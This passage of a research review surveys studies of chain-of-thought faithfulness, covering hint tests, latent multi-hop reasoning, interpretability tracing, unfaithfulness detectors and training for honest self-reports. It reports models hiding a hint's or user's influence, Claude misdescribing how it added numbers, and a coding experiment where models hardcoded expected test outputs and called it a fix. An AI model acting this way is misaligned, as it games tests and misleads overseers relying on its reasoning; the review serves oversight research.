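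*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tries to produce chains of thought whose origin is known. For one set, the model solves a problem normally. For another, it receives the correct answer and has to write convincing steps that lead to it. The origin of the second set is still uncertain, because a model that receives the answer may also solve the problem.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report tests like these whenever they present a chain of thought as an explanation. Of the 217 papers in their survey that depended on faithful chains, 186 relied on them for their method and 31 for safety or deployment. The share of such papers did not fall over the period. Such papers made up 14 of the 37 on autonomous robots and 3 of the 13 on law and finance.

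### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this case relies too heavily on the hint test. They argue that a chain of thought has to leave things out because it is a short text about a very large computation. A chain that omits the hint may only be incomplete, and what it does include may still be accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava used questions from OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy with three kinds of hint. One quoted a Stanford professor, one put the answer in the question's metadata, and one marked the answer with black squares. With three small models, the hint test gave the usual poor result, as the chains didn't mention the hint in about 80% or more of the switched answers. They then put these apparently unfaithful chains through two other tests. The table shows the results for the professor hint on ARC-Easy.

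| Model | Switched answers whose chain does not mention the hint | Of these, answer changes when dots replace the chain | Of these, answer changes after unlearning a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 39% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 56% | 89% |

The last two columns leave out chains the test could not handle, and the 89% comes from only 28 chains. Results also vary a lot by dataset. On StrategyQA, neither test changed any of the Gemma model's 83 answers.

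The middle column supports the objection, because many chains without the hint did influence the answer. The last column supports it much less strongly, because the unlearning test includes only cases in which the model also gives the hinted answer without writing a chain. In these cases, the hint had already produced the answer without written reasoning.

Some of the paper's examples also contain reasoning chains that would give a reader a wrong idea of why the model chose its answer, not just an incomplete one. In one, the question is about an electrical path, but the chain treats it as a physical path that has to stay clear of obstructions. Others contain factual errors that were absent without the hint.

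### One truthful chain among sixteen

If chains omit the hint for lack of space, some of them should mention it when the model writes many. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 chains per question and kept the n chains whose answer switched to the hinted one. If c of these mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k chains includes at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

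C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The reported score is the average over all questions.

For example, suppose 32 chains switched to the hinted answer and 4 of them mentioned the hint. Then faithful@1 is 4/32, or 0.125, and faithful@16 is 1 − C(28, 16) / C(32, 16), or about 0.95.

With the professor hint, the Gemma model's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models in the table stayed below 0.5. All three models' scores hardly rose with the metadata and black squares hints. Of two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like the small ones, but Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

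A user normally receives one chain, and in the example the probability that it mentions the hint is 12.5%. If the user receives one of the 28 chains that omit the hint, they do not learn about it from the explanation, even if another run produces a more truthful chain. Faithful@1 is therefore the relevant measure for the explanation a user actually receives. A high faithful@16 shows that the model can write an account that includes the hint, which may help an auditor who can sample many chains and knows what to look for.

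Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that the model is only occasionally faithful and their measure cherry-picks those occasions. They reply that the score rises steadily with k, which they think random faithfulness would not produce. But the formula makes the score rise with k whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason for the difference.

They also reply that random faithfulness would give similar curves for all hints, whereas only the professor hint produced a steep rise. But chance alone would produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one if the hints had different starting rates. In the hint test on ARC-Easy, the Gemma model mentioned the professor in about 17% of switched answers and the metadata in 0.4%. If each chain mentioned each hint independently at these rates, at least one of 16 chains would mention the professor 95% of the time and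 the metadata 7% of the time.

The judge was also unreliable. In a check of 100 chains by hand, only 36% of those it had flagged as acknowledging the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real acknowledgments. It wrongly flagged about 11% of the chains without one. If such errors were independent, the judge would wrongly flag at least one of 16 chains with no acknowledgment more than 80% of the time. The flat curves for the other hints show that the errors can't be spread that evenly, but these errors may have contributed to the rise for the professor hint.

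### How much of the hint's effect passes through the chain

Zaman and Srivastava's better argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect that a hint has through the chain from the effect it has directly. Let x be the question and c the chain written for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint, c_h the chain written for that version, and p the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

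direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose we add a hint to the "Barracuda" question that a professor thinks the label is Mushroom Records. Without the hint, and with the chain the model wrote for the plain question, the probability of Mushroom Records is 0.05. Adding the hint but keeping that chain raises the probability to 0.15, a direct effect of 0.10. Leaving out the hint but using the chain the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.65, an indirect effect of 0.60. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the chain, even if the chain never mentions the professor.

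For the three small models and the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, and smaller for the Gemma model on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chain counteracted the hint.

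This is good evidence that these chains influence the answer, but it does not show that they give the model's real reasons. A chain usually ends by stating its answer, as Lanham and colleagues note, so a chain that supports Mushroom Records will make the model more likely to choose it. The model may still have argued for that label because of the professor's opinion. In Barez and colleagues' terms, such a chain has causal relevance but lacks completeness, because it omits the fact that would most change a reader's opinion of the answer.

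### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

A chain with some influential steps would still be useful if readers could identify those steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered and then tested whether language models could tell this from the text.

They used small Qwen3 models and 180 mathematics problems. At each step of a response, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached the original final answer. Let V(t) be this share after step t. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is:

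A(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1)

They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the share by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences suggesting it might have made a mistake. The first made no difference, but the second led the model to a sign error in the position of a point and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

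Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps for the smallest model with its thinking mode off. Language models did poorly at judging the importance of steps from the text, and the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Du and colleagues then trained models specifically for this task. In responses with a wrong final answer, 55–60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum the noise allowed. In correct responses, only 8–16% were. The models may have succeeded on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those responses is often the one that states the answer.

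People may not do much better. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how strongly a step supported the model's answer, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step. But participants rated support, not influence, so the result mainly shows that the two are different.

Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a version of the hint test, using 100 stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. The model judged the author not to be in the wrong 95% of the time when the prompt included a cue suggesting that answer, compared with 37% without the cue. Adding the cue also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. With the cue, the answer was usually settled before the model wrote anything, so a chain could mention the cue and still contain no step that changed the answer.

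A step can have a low advantage even if the model used it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any starting point. A step that works out part of the expression may be necessary for the answer, but its advantage is zero because the model would have written it anyway. Likewise, the step "Barracuda is on Little Queen" would have zero advantage if the model always wrote it, even if the model could not find the label without it.

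## What the model computes between the facts

Suppose a language model is asked the "Barracuda" question without any articles and immediately answers "Portrait Records". It has written no steps that anyone could check or edit, but it may still have identified *Little Queen* before answering. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning. They look for it in the numbers the model computes between reading the question and producing the first word of the answer.

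A language model computes in layers, typically several dozen. In each layer, every input token has its own long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Attention, one part of the layer, moves information between tokens, and another part processes each token's state separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's state in the final layer. If it identifies *Little Queen* before predicting the answer, some earlier state should contain information about the album.

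### Reading a hidden state and replacing it

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a state from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W × norm(x))

Here x is the hidden state, norm rescales it, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Little" gets a high probability halfway through the model, the state probably represents the album.

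*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a method that can recover whole names. Researchers copy the hidden state into a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. The model then describes whatever the copied state represents. If it writes that *Little Queen* is an album by Heart, the state contained enough information to identify the album.

Both methods can show that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. A state for "Barracuda" might represent the album because the two names often appear together, even though the model gets the label directly from the song. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that reasoning mostly takes place in hidden states, but treats such readings as only suggestive unless an intervention supports them.

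The usual intervention is to replace a state and see whether the answer changes. For example, researchers could replace the state for *Little Queen* with one for *Dreamboat Annie*, an earlier Heart album on Mushroom Records. If the model then answers "Mushroom Records", the replaced state affects the answer. But the new state might already contain the label as well as the album, so the answer could change without a second hop. Replacement can also create a combination of states that no ordinary question would produce, which the model may handle unusually.

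### Testing each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", whose bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer" with "a plagiarist". If the model identifies the singer, that token should be more probable with the original wording.

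For the second hop, they changed the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increases the probability of Stevie Wonder:

x′ = x + α∇r(x)

Here r(x) is the log-probability of the bridge entity and α is the size of the change. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test succeeded in the layer with the best result. Chance is 50% in every row.

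| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for 46% of prompts when the comparison was another song. The separate success rates of 71% and 64% would give about 45% even if the two hops were unrelated, so the joint figure adds little to them. Yang and colleagues instead compare it with a chance rate of 25%.

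The results varied a lot by question type. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed the threshold for strong evidence of both hops. The abstract describes such types as using the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts, but the threshold for both hops together was 64%, or 0.8 × 0.8.

These tests count any change in the right direction, however small, so they suggest that the bridge entity often has some influence on the answer, but not that it usually determines it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two-step route may not be the main one.

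### When the first hop comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they prompted each model with "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if the model still answered Yoko Ono.

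They then used Patchscopes on questions the models answered correctly. Depending on the model, they could read the bridge entity at the word "Imagine" in 46–75% of cases and the answer at the last word of the question in 71–86%, on average in a later layer. They also found signs that relevant information moved from "Imagine" to the last word in 78–97% of cases, partly by blocking attention between the two words and checking whether the answer changed.

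The models also failed on some questions even though they could answer each hop separately. The bridge entity was still readable in 41–78% of these failures, but in four of the six models it appeared later on average than when the model answered correctly. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies John Lennon so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his wife.

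To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue. This "back-patching" gives the model more layers to finish its computation. The two figures in the last column are for back-patching at the song title and at the last word.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable | Failures that back-patching can repair |
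|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% / 62% |

The repair rates are less impressive than they look, because a failure counts as repairable if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gives the right answer. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues do not propose back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which combination will work.

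If their account is right, it also helps explain why models answer better when they write out intermediate steps. Once the model has written "Barracuda is on Little Queen", the album is part of its input, and it can use every layer to find the record label.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the clearest example of latent two-hop reasoning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin".

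To trace the computation, researchers built a second model that approximately reproduces part of the first one using 30 million features. A feature is a component that becomes active in response to something specific, often something a person can recognize, such as Texas or the idea of a capital. For a given text, software graphs how the active features influence each other and the output. In one graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make the word "Austin" more likely.

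The graph describes the second model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then gave Claude a similar text about Oakland and found the features for California. When they replaced the "Texas" features with these while Claude processed the original text, it answered "Sacramento".

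This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, because changing the intermediate state produced the answer that a two-step computation would give. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut, so Claude seems to have both combined the facts and used a more direct association.

It is unclear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the examples they published are successful cases. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. The graphs also leave out how Claude's attention patterns are computed, so they don't explain why Claude moved information from one word to another.

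### Longer chains and shortcuts

The order of first hop, then second hop may not hold for longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, two small and fairly old models.

On two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the bridge entity was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. This order doesn't fit a strict hop-by-hop computation, which would need the bridge entity before it could produce the answer.

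Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them. In this account, an early answer works like an intuition that later computation can support or overrule. The model may also partly guess from the wording. If a question asks for a continent, for example, only a few answers are possible, and one may become readable before the model has worked through any hops. Patchscopes output from early layers is also noisy, though the order on four-hop questions stayed the same after filtering.

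In the survey *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that models tend to form a readable representation of the bridge entity when they combine facts, and to skip it when they have learned a direct association between the question and the answer. In one set of experiments they describe, removing such shortcuts cut performance to about a third. The survey also covers work by Ju and colleagues, who traced some failures of knowledge editing to neurons that link the first entity directly to the last. Such a link can still lead to the old answer after one of the facts in between is edited.

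The training text also seems to matter. According to Pan and colleagues, small models trained on artificial facts first memorize answers and only much later start to combine facts. They start sooner when the training data contains more combined facts relative to single ones, but ordinary text often contains too few combined facts.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the Dallas example, an ordinary explanation ("Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin") would describe part of the computation quite well. An ordinary explanation of addition would be less accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the model estimates the total, while another works out the last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

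Some of the features involved work like entries in a lookup table. Barez and colleagues describe one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers during training. Its explanation can therefore differ from the method it uses, and training doesn't necessarily make the two match.

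Barez and colleagues class this example as a latent shortcut, a category in which they consider the written reasoning "lossy, not false". That seems too generous. The school method and the traced computation both work out the last digit, so an explanation that mentioned only that step would be only incomplete. But Claude also claimed to have carried a 1 and added the tens, and the published account contains no such steps.

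Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, but tracing can also help when a model writes its steps first. When Claude solved a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they added a hint that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backward from the hint and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

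### When the answer forms

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, published in May 2026, compares a model's internal state with the text it writes at every step of a chain of thought. It covers nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of reasoning questions.

After each step, the researchers used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the model's hidden states. They counted the model as committed if this probability was above 0.3. Software also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Alignment is the share of steps at which these two yes-or-no labels agree.

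The table applies this to an invented chain of thought about "Barracuda".

| Step | Internal probability of the answer | Answer in the text so far? | Labels agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question asks for a record company. | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Barracuda is a song by Heart. | 0.60 | No | No |
| It is on Little Queen. | 0.60 | No | No |
| Little Queen was released by Portrait Records. | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
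| The answer is Portrait Records. | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |

The labels agree at three of five steps, so alignment is 60%. Alignment averaged 61.9% in the study, but ranged from 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of exam questions to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA.

The researchers also sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types and classed 58.0% of them as "confabulated" continuation, meaning that the labels disagree and the internal probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The third step in the table would qualify, even though it is true and the model may have found the record label by way of *Little Queen* before it wrote anything. The text would then be a late but accurate report. An answer that forms early shows that the model didn't need the later text to reach it, but doesn't show that the text is false.

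A step also counts as confabulated if the text already contains the answer while the internal probability stays near zero, which is the opposite of early commitment. This may be common, because about 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the internal answer was not two or more steps ahead of the text. The 58.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models keep writing after they have settled on an answer.

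Because both labels refer to the correct answer, a model that settles early on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one is scored as perfectly aligned, since the internal probability of the right answer stays low and the text never contains it. The software would also count the text as having reached the answer if the chain mentions the correct option while still comparing it with others.

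Other evidence does suggest that many of the confabulated steps are unnecessary. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced the text of steps that fit only the confabulated type, but fell more when they replaced neighboring or random steps. Accuracy was also 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the chain off at one of these steps than at a random step.

Another check removed the part of the hidden state that points toward the answer's token. At the strongest of several settings, this changed whether the answer was correct for 55% of questions, but the sample had only 20 questions. The result is also weak evidence that the answer was determined early. The effect peaked in the late layers, just before the model selects its next word from these same states, so removing a word's direction there will make that word less likely.

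ProsQA raises a different doubt, about whether the answer forms as early as claimed. Alignment there was low for every model, supposedly because the answer formed long before the text reached it. But the models tested without written steps got almost none of these questions right, compared with more than 94% when they wrote steps. They should not have needed the steps if the answer had been settled at the start. Perhaps the first written step was enough to settle the answer, or perhaps the logit lens picked up a likely candidate that was not yet the model's answer.

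### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from hidden states

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, presented VERITAS, a detector that labels whole chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. It reads hidden states with a variant of the logit lens:

p = softmax(W × norm(J × x))

The added matrix J estimates how a state in an earlier layer typically affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones. The result shows which words the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

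VERITAS divides each chain into five parts and compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question. From the differences, it selects words, such as "text", "provided" and "assess", whose directions in the hidden states are more typical of faithful chains. A simple classifier then labels a new chain as faithful or unfaithful based on how strongly its hidden states match these words and how the match changes across layers and parts.

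The examples that the classifier learns from need labels, and these come from two sources:

- **BonaFide** has 1,016 chains whose answers follow a misleading hint. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and 87.5% do not.
- **FaithCoT-Bench** has 1,304 chains that expert annotators labeled. They cover algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains. Guessing gives 0.50. Each column is for one of the two models whose hidden states Wang and colleagues used.

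| Chains | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Algebra | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Logic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Misconceptions | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Biomedicine | 0.64 | 0.62 |

VERITAS beat the other methods in the comparison, including language models that judged only the text and scored 0.58 and 0.43 on BonaFide. These low scores are weak evidence that a detector needs hidden states. The BonaFide label depends on whether the chain mentions using the hint, which a careful reader can usually see, and the judges had only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

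The labels also limit what the detector can learn. Like any hint test, BonaFide covers only one cause of the answer. The labels in FaithCoT-Bench are judgments by human annotators, who cannot directly observe a model's computation. A detector that reproduced these labels perfectly would repeat the annotators' mistakes.

An even more basic problem is that the hidden states VERITAS reads can come from a different model than the one that wrote the chain. Ten models wrote the chains in BonaFide, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang and colleagues fed all the finished chains to Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded those two models' hidden states. For a chain written by Gemini, the detector therefore measures how a small Qwen or Llama model processes the text, not what Gemini computed while writing it.

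## Training models to report their own reasoning

Training a model to describe its own reasoning requires a signal that depends on that reasoning. Researchers can get one by changing the question, running the model again, and checking whether the new answer is the one the original explanation would lead a reader to expect. Readers' ratings don't provide such a signal, and neither do rewards for correct answers or well-supported steps.

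### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates explanations by their counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a different question. A good explanation is general, so it reveals how the model handles other questions, and precise, so the reader's inferences match the model's actual answers.

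Suppose a model answers "Portrait Records" to the "Barracuda" question, and someone then edits the articles to give Mushroom Records as the label of *Little Queen*. A reader who was given the usual two-step derivation will expect the answer to change to "Mushroom Records", while one who was told "I remember that Barracuda came out on Portrait Records" will expect "Portrait Records" again.

| How the model answers | Answer after the edit | Prediction from the derivation | Prediction from "I remember" |
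|---|---|---|---|
| From song to album, then to label | Mushroom Records | Right | Wrong |
| Recall from training | Portrait Records | Wrong | Right |
| Any record company in the articles | Mushroom Records | Right | Wrong |

In the top two rows, the true explanation gives the right prediction. In the bottom row, the derivation is false but the prediction is still right. A different edit, such as adding a sentence about Heart's earlier label, could expose this shortcut. Simulatability can distinguish two processes only if they give different answers to the test questions.

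The test also needs a baseline, because anyone who sees the edited articles might guess "Mushroom Records" without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) provides one by having people and language models predict the answer before and after they see the explanation.

### Rewarding explanations that allow correct predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a training signal. The model answers a question x with a chain of thought r and an answer y, and separately gives an answer y′ to a changed question x′. Another language model, the simulator g, then tries to predict y′:

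F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

The simulator also makes a second prediction without the chain r. Subtracting that prediction's score from F shows whether the chain helped the simulator (+1), misled it (−1) or made no difference (0). Training gives more weight to chains that helped or misled. For a model that recalls the label of "Barracuda", the "I remember" explanation would score +1 if the simulator would otherwise have trusted the edited articles.

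When a chain leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it up to ten times, until the simulator gets the answer right. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Most of the experiments build on the hint test. The original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. To score well, the chain has to mention the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer, and must not claim such influence otherwise. Hase and Potts combine the two requirements in one measure:

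G = √(share of influenced answers recognized × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator recognized from 12% to 87%. False alarms were below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to attribute every answer to the cue. Prompting for faithful reasoning worked less well. With Qwen3-235B, the best of several prompts left G 25 points lower than training did.

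Rewriting also sped up training on exam questions, bringing G to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten. Reinforcement learning lengthened the chains from an average of 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting barely changed their length.

### Passing the test without reporting the process

In one published example, the narrator ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving for breakfast. The prompt includes the question of whether this was morally unacceptable and the user's view that it was not. Before training, the model described the act as minor in its chain of thought and answered no, without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

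That sentence gives the simulator the information it needs, since the model does answer yes without the cue. But the rewriting instructions call for such statements, so the model may have learned a formula for prompts that contain an opinion. The chain also comes before the answer, so a statement that the model will defer to the user can help cause it to defer.

Hase and Potts kept six cues out of training to test whether the model had learned only a narrow formula. On exam questions with these cues, G for Qwen3-235B rose from 35% to 70%. They also trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on one set of exam questions, and G rose by 28–47 points on three other datasets. The skill is evidently not tied to one wording or topic.

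It did not carry over to cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Even after training on such cues, G rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have handled both kinds of cue, though part of the problem may be that language models handle negation badly.

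The results for ordinary changes to a question are more discouraging. A language model wrote related questions, for example by turning "most" into "least". Predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better chains. There was no gain on general exam questions. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on these related questions. This suggests that the model learned to report a certain kind of influence and not its reasoning in general.

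Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint from the prompt is not necessarily unfaithful, and that training a model to mention hints does little to make the other steps in its reasoning faithful.

A harder test would use causes that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a procedure for finding them. A language model looks for unexpected behavior in another model's responses, and an agent then runs 5–15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. Each investigation costs about $1–2. In reasoning models, the procedure found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought.

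### Routing the answer through the chain

Another approach is to change how much the answer depends on the written text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two paths from the prompt P to the answer A. On one, information passes through the chain of thought C. On the other, it goes straight from P to A. They set three requirements for a faithful chain:

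- **Sufficiency.** The chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness.** Once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain changes the answer.

The sufficiency measure is how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when given the reasoning chain. A chain that states its answer will score well, whatever process produced it.

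For the other two, they use attention masks, which block chosen connections between tokens. Blocking those from the answer back to the prompt gives the probabilities p(A | C), and blocking those from the answer back to the chain gives p(A | P). The researchers compare each with the unmasked probabilities:

direct effect = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model normally gives Portrait Records a probability of 0.9 and Mushroom Records 0.1. If blocking the prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, the direct effect is zero. If blocking the chain changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, necessity is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so the model was using its chain.

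Even with the mask, the answer can depend on more than the chain's words, because it can draw on the hidden states at the chain's tokens. The model computes these states while the prompt is still available to them, so they may contain information from the prompt that the words don't express. The earlier design by Viteri and colleagues avoids this by giving the model only the text of the chain.

Jia and colleagues also use a gradient-based version, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. The prompt's share of this sensitivity indicates a direct path, and the chain's share indicates necessity. To check the measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures ranked Qwen higher, as expected, but the masked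 necessity measure ranked DeepSeek higher. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for choosing among measures, and Jia and colleagues describe all of them as diagnostics, not definitive tests.

### From measures to training

These measures do not become part of the reward. Jia and colleagues keep ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct results, and change only how the model learns from its responses. They tried four changes:

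- **Update mask.** The answer cannot attend to the prompt while the software computes the update.
- **Gradient mask.** The computation stays the same, but the learning signal cannot pass through the connections from answer to prompt.
- **CoT Gradient.** Only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- **FACT.** The software disturbs the prompt's hidden states in the most harmful direction, and the model learns to cope.

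The first experiment used arithmetic problems that each came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a model with 1 billion parameters increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four changes raised the share of chains that contained the guessed number. This measure is loose because a chain that solves the problem correctly will contain the guessed number whenever the guess is right. A better check altered the number in either the prompt or the chain to see how much the answer depended on each. Under ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the number in the prompt. With three of the four changes, the number in the chain remained at least about as influential as the one in the prompt.

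In the second experiment, models were asked to repair faulty code and rewarded only for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain almost never revealed the table. It did so much more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, though the cheating continued. In the published examples, these chains include the table, so a programmer would spot the trick, but they misdescribe it as a "corrected version" of the code.

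The third experiment most directly addresses the objection that models just learn the test. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The model followed the hints about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. After CoT Gradient, its chains still disclosed the hint in some form in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, while disclosure declined under ordinary training. The model could not have learned a formula for disclosing hints from this training, because the training problems contained none, but the experiment still tests only one kind of influence.

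### The cost in accuracy

On the mathematics problems without hints, CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training throughout. Hase and Potts report that their method usually lowers accuracy by 1–2 points. They did not reward correct answers at the same time, and they expect that doing so would remove most of the loss.

These losses are small compared with the 13-point drop on exam questions that Viteri and colleagues reported. That drop probably occurred because their model no longer had access to the question when it answered. After CoT Gradient, the model still receives the full prompt when it answers, so it can still go directly from the prompt to the answer. This helps preserve accuracy but gives only a weak guarantee that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

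### Making explanations and behavior agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general training objective. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They would also score related responses together, with a function φ that is 0 if two responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't:

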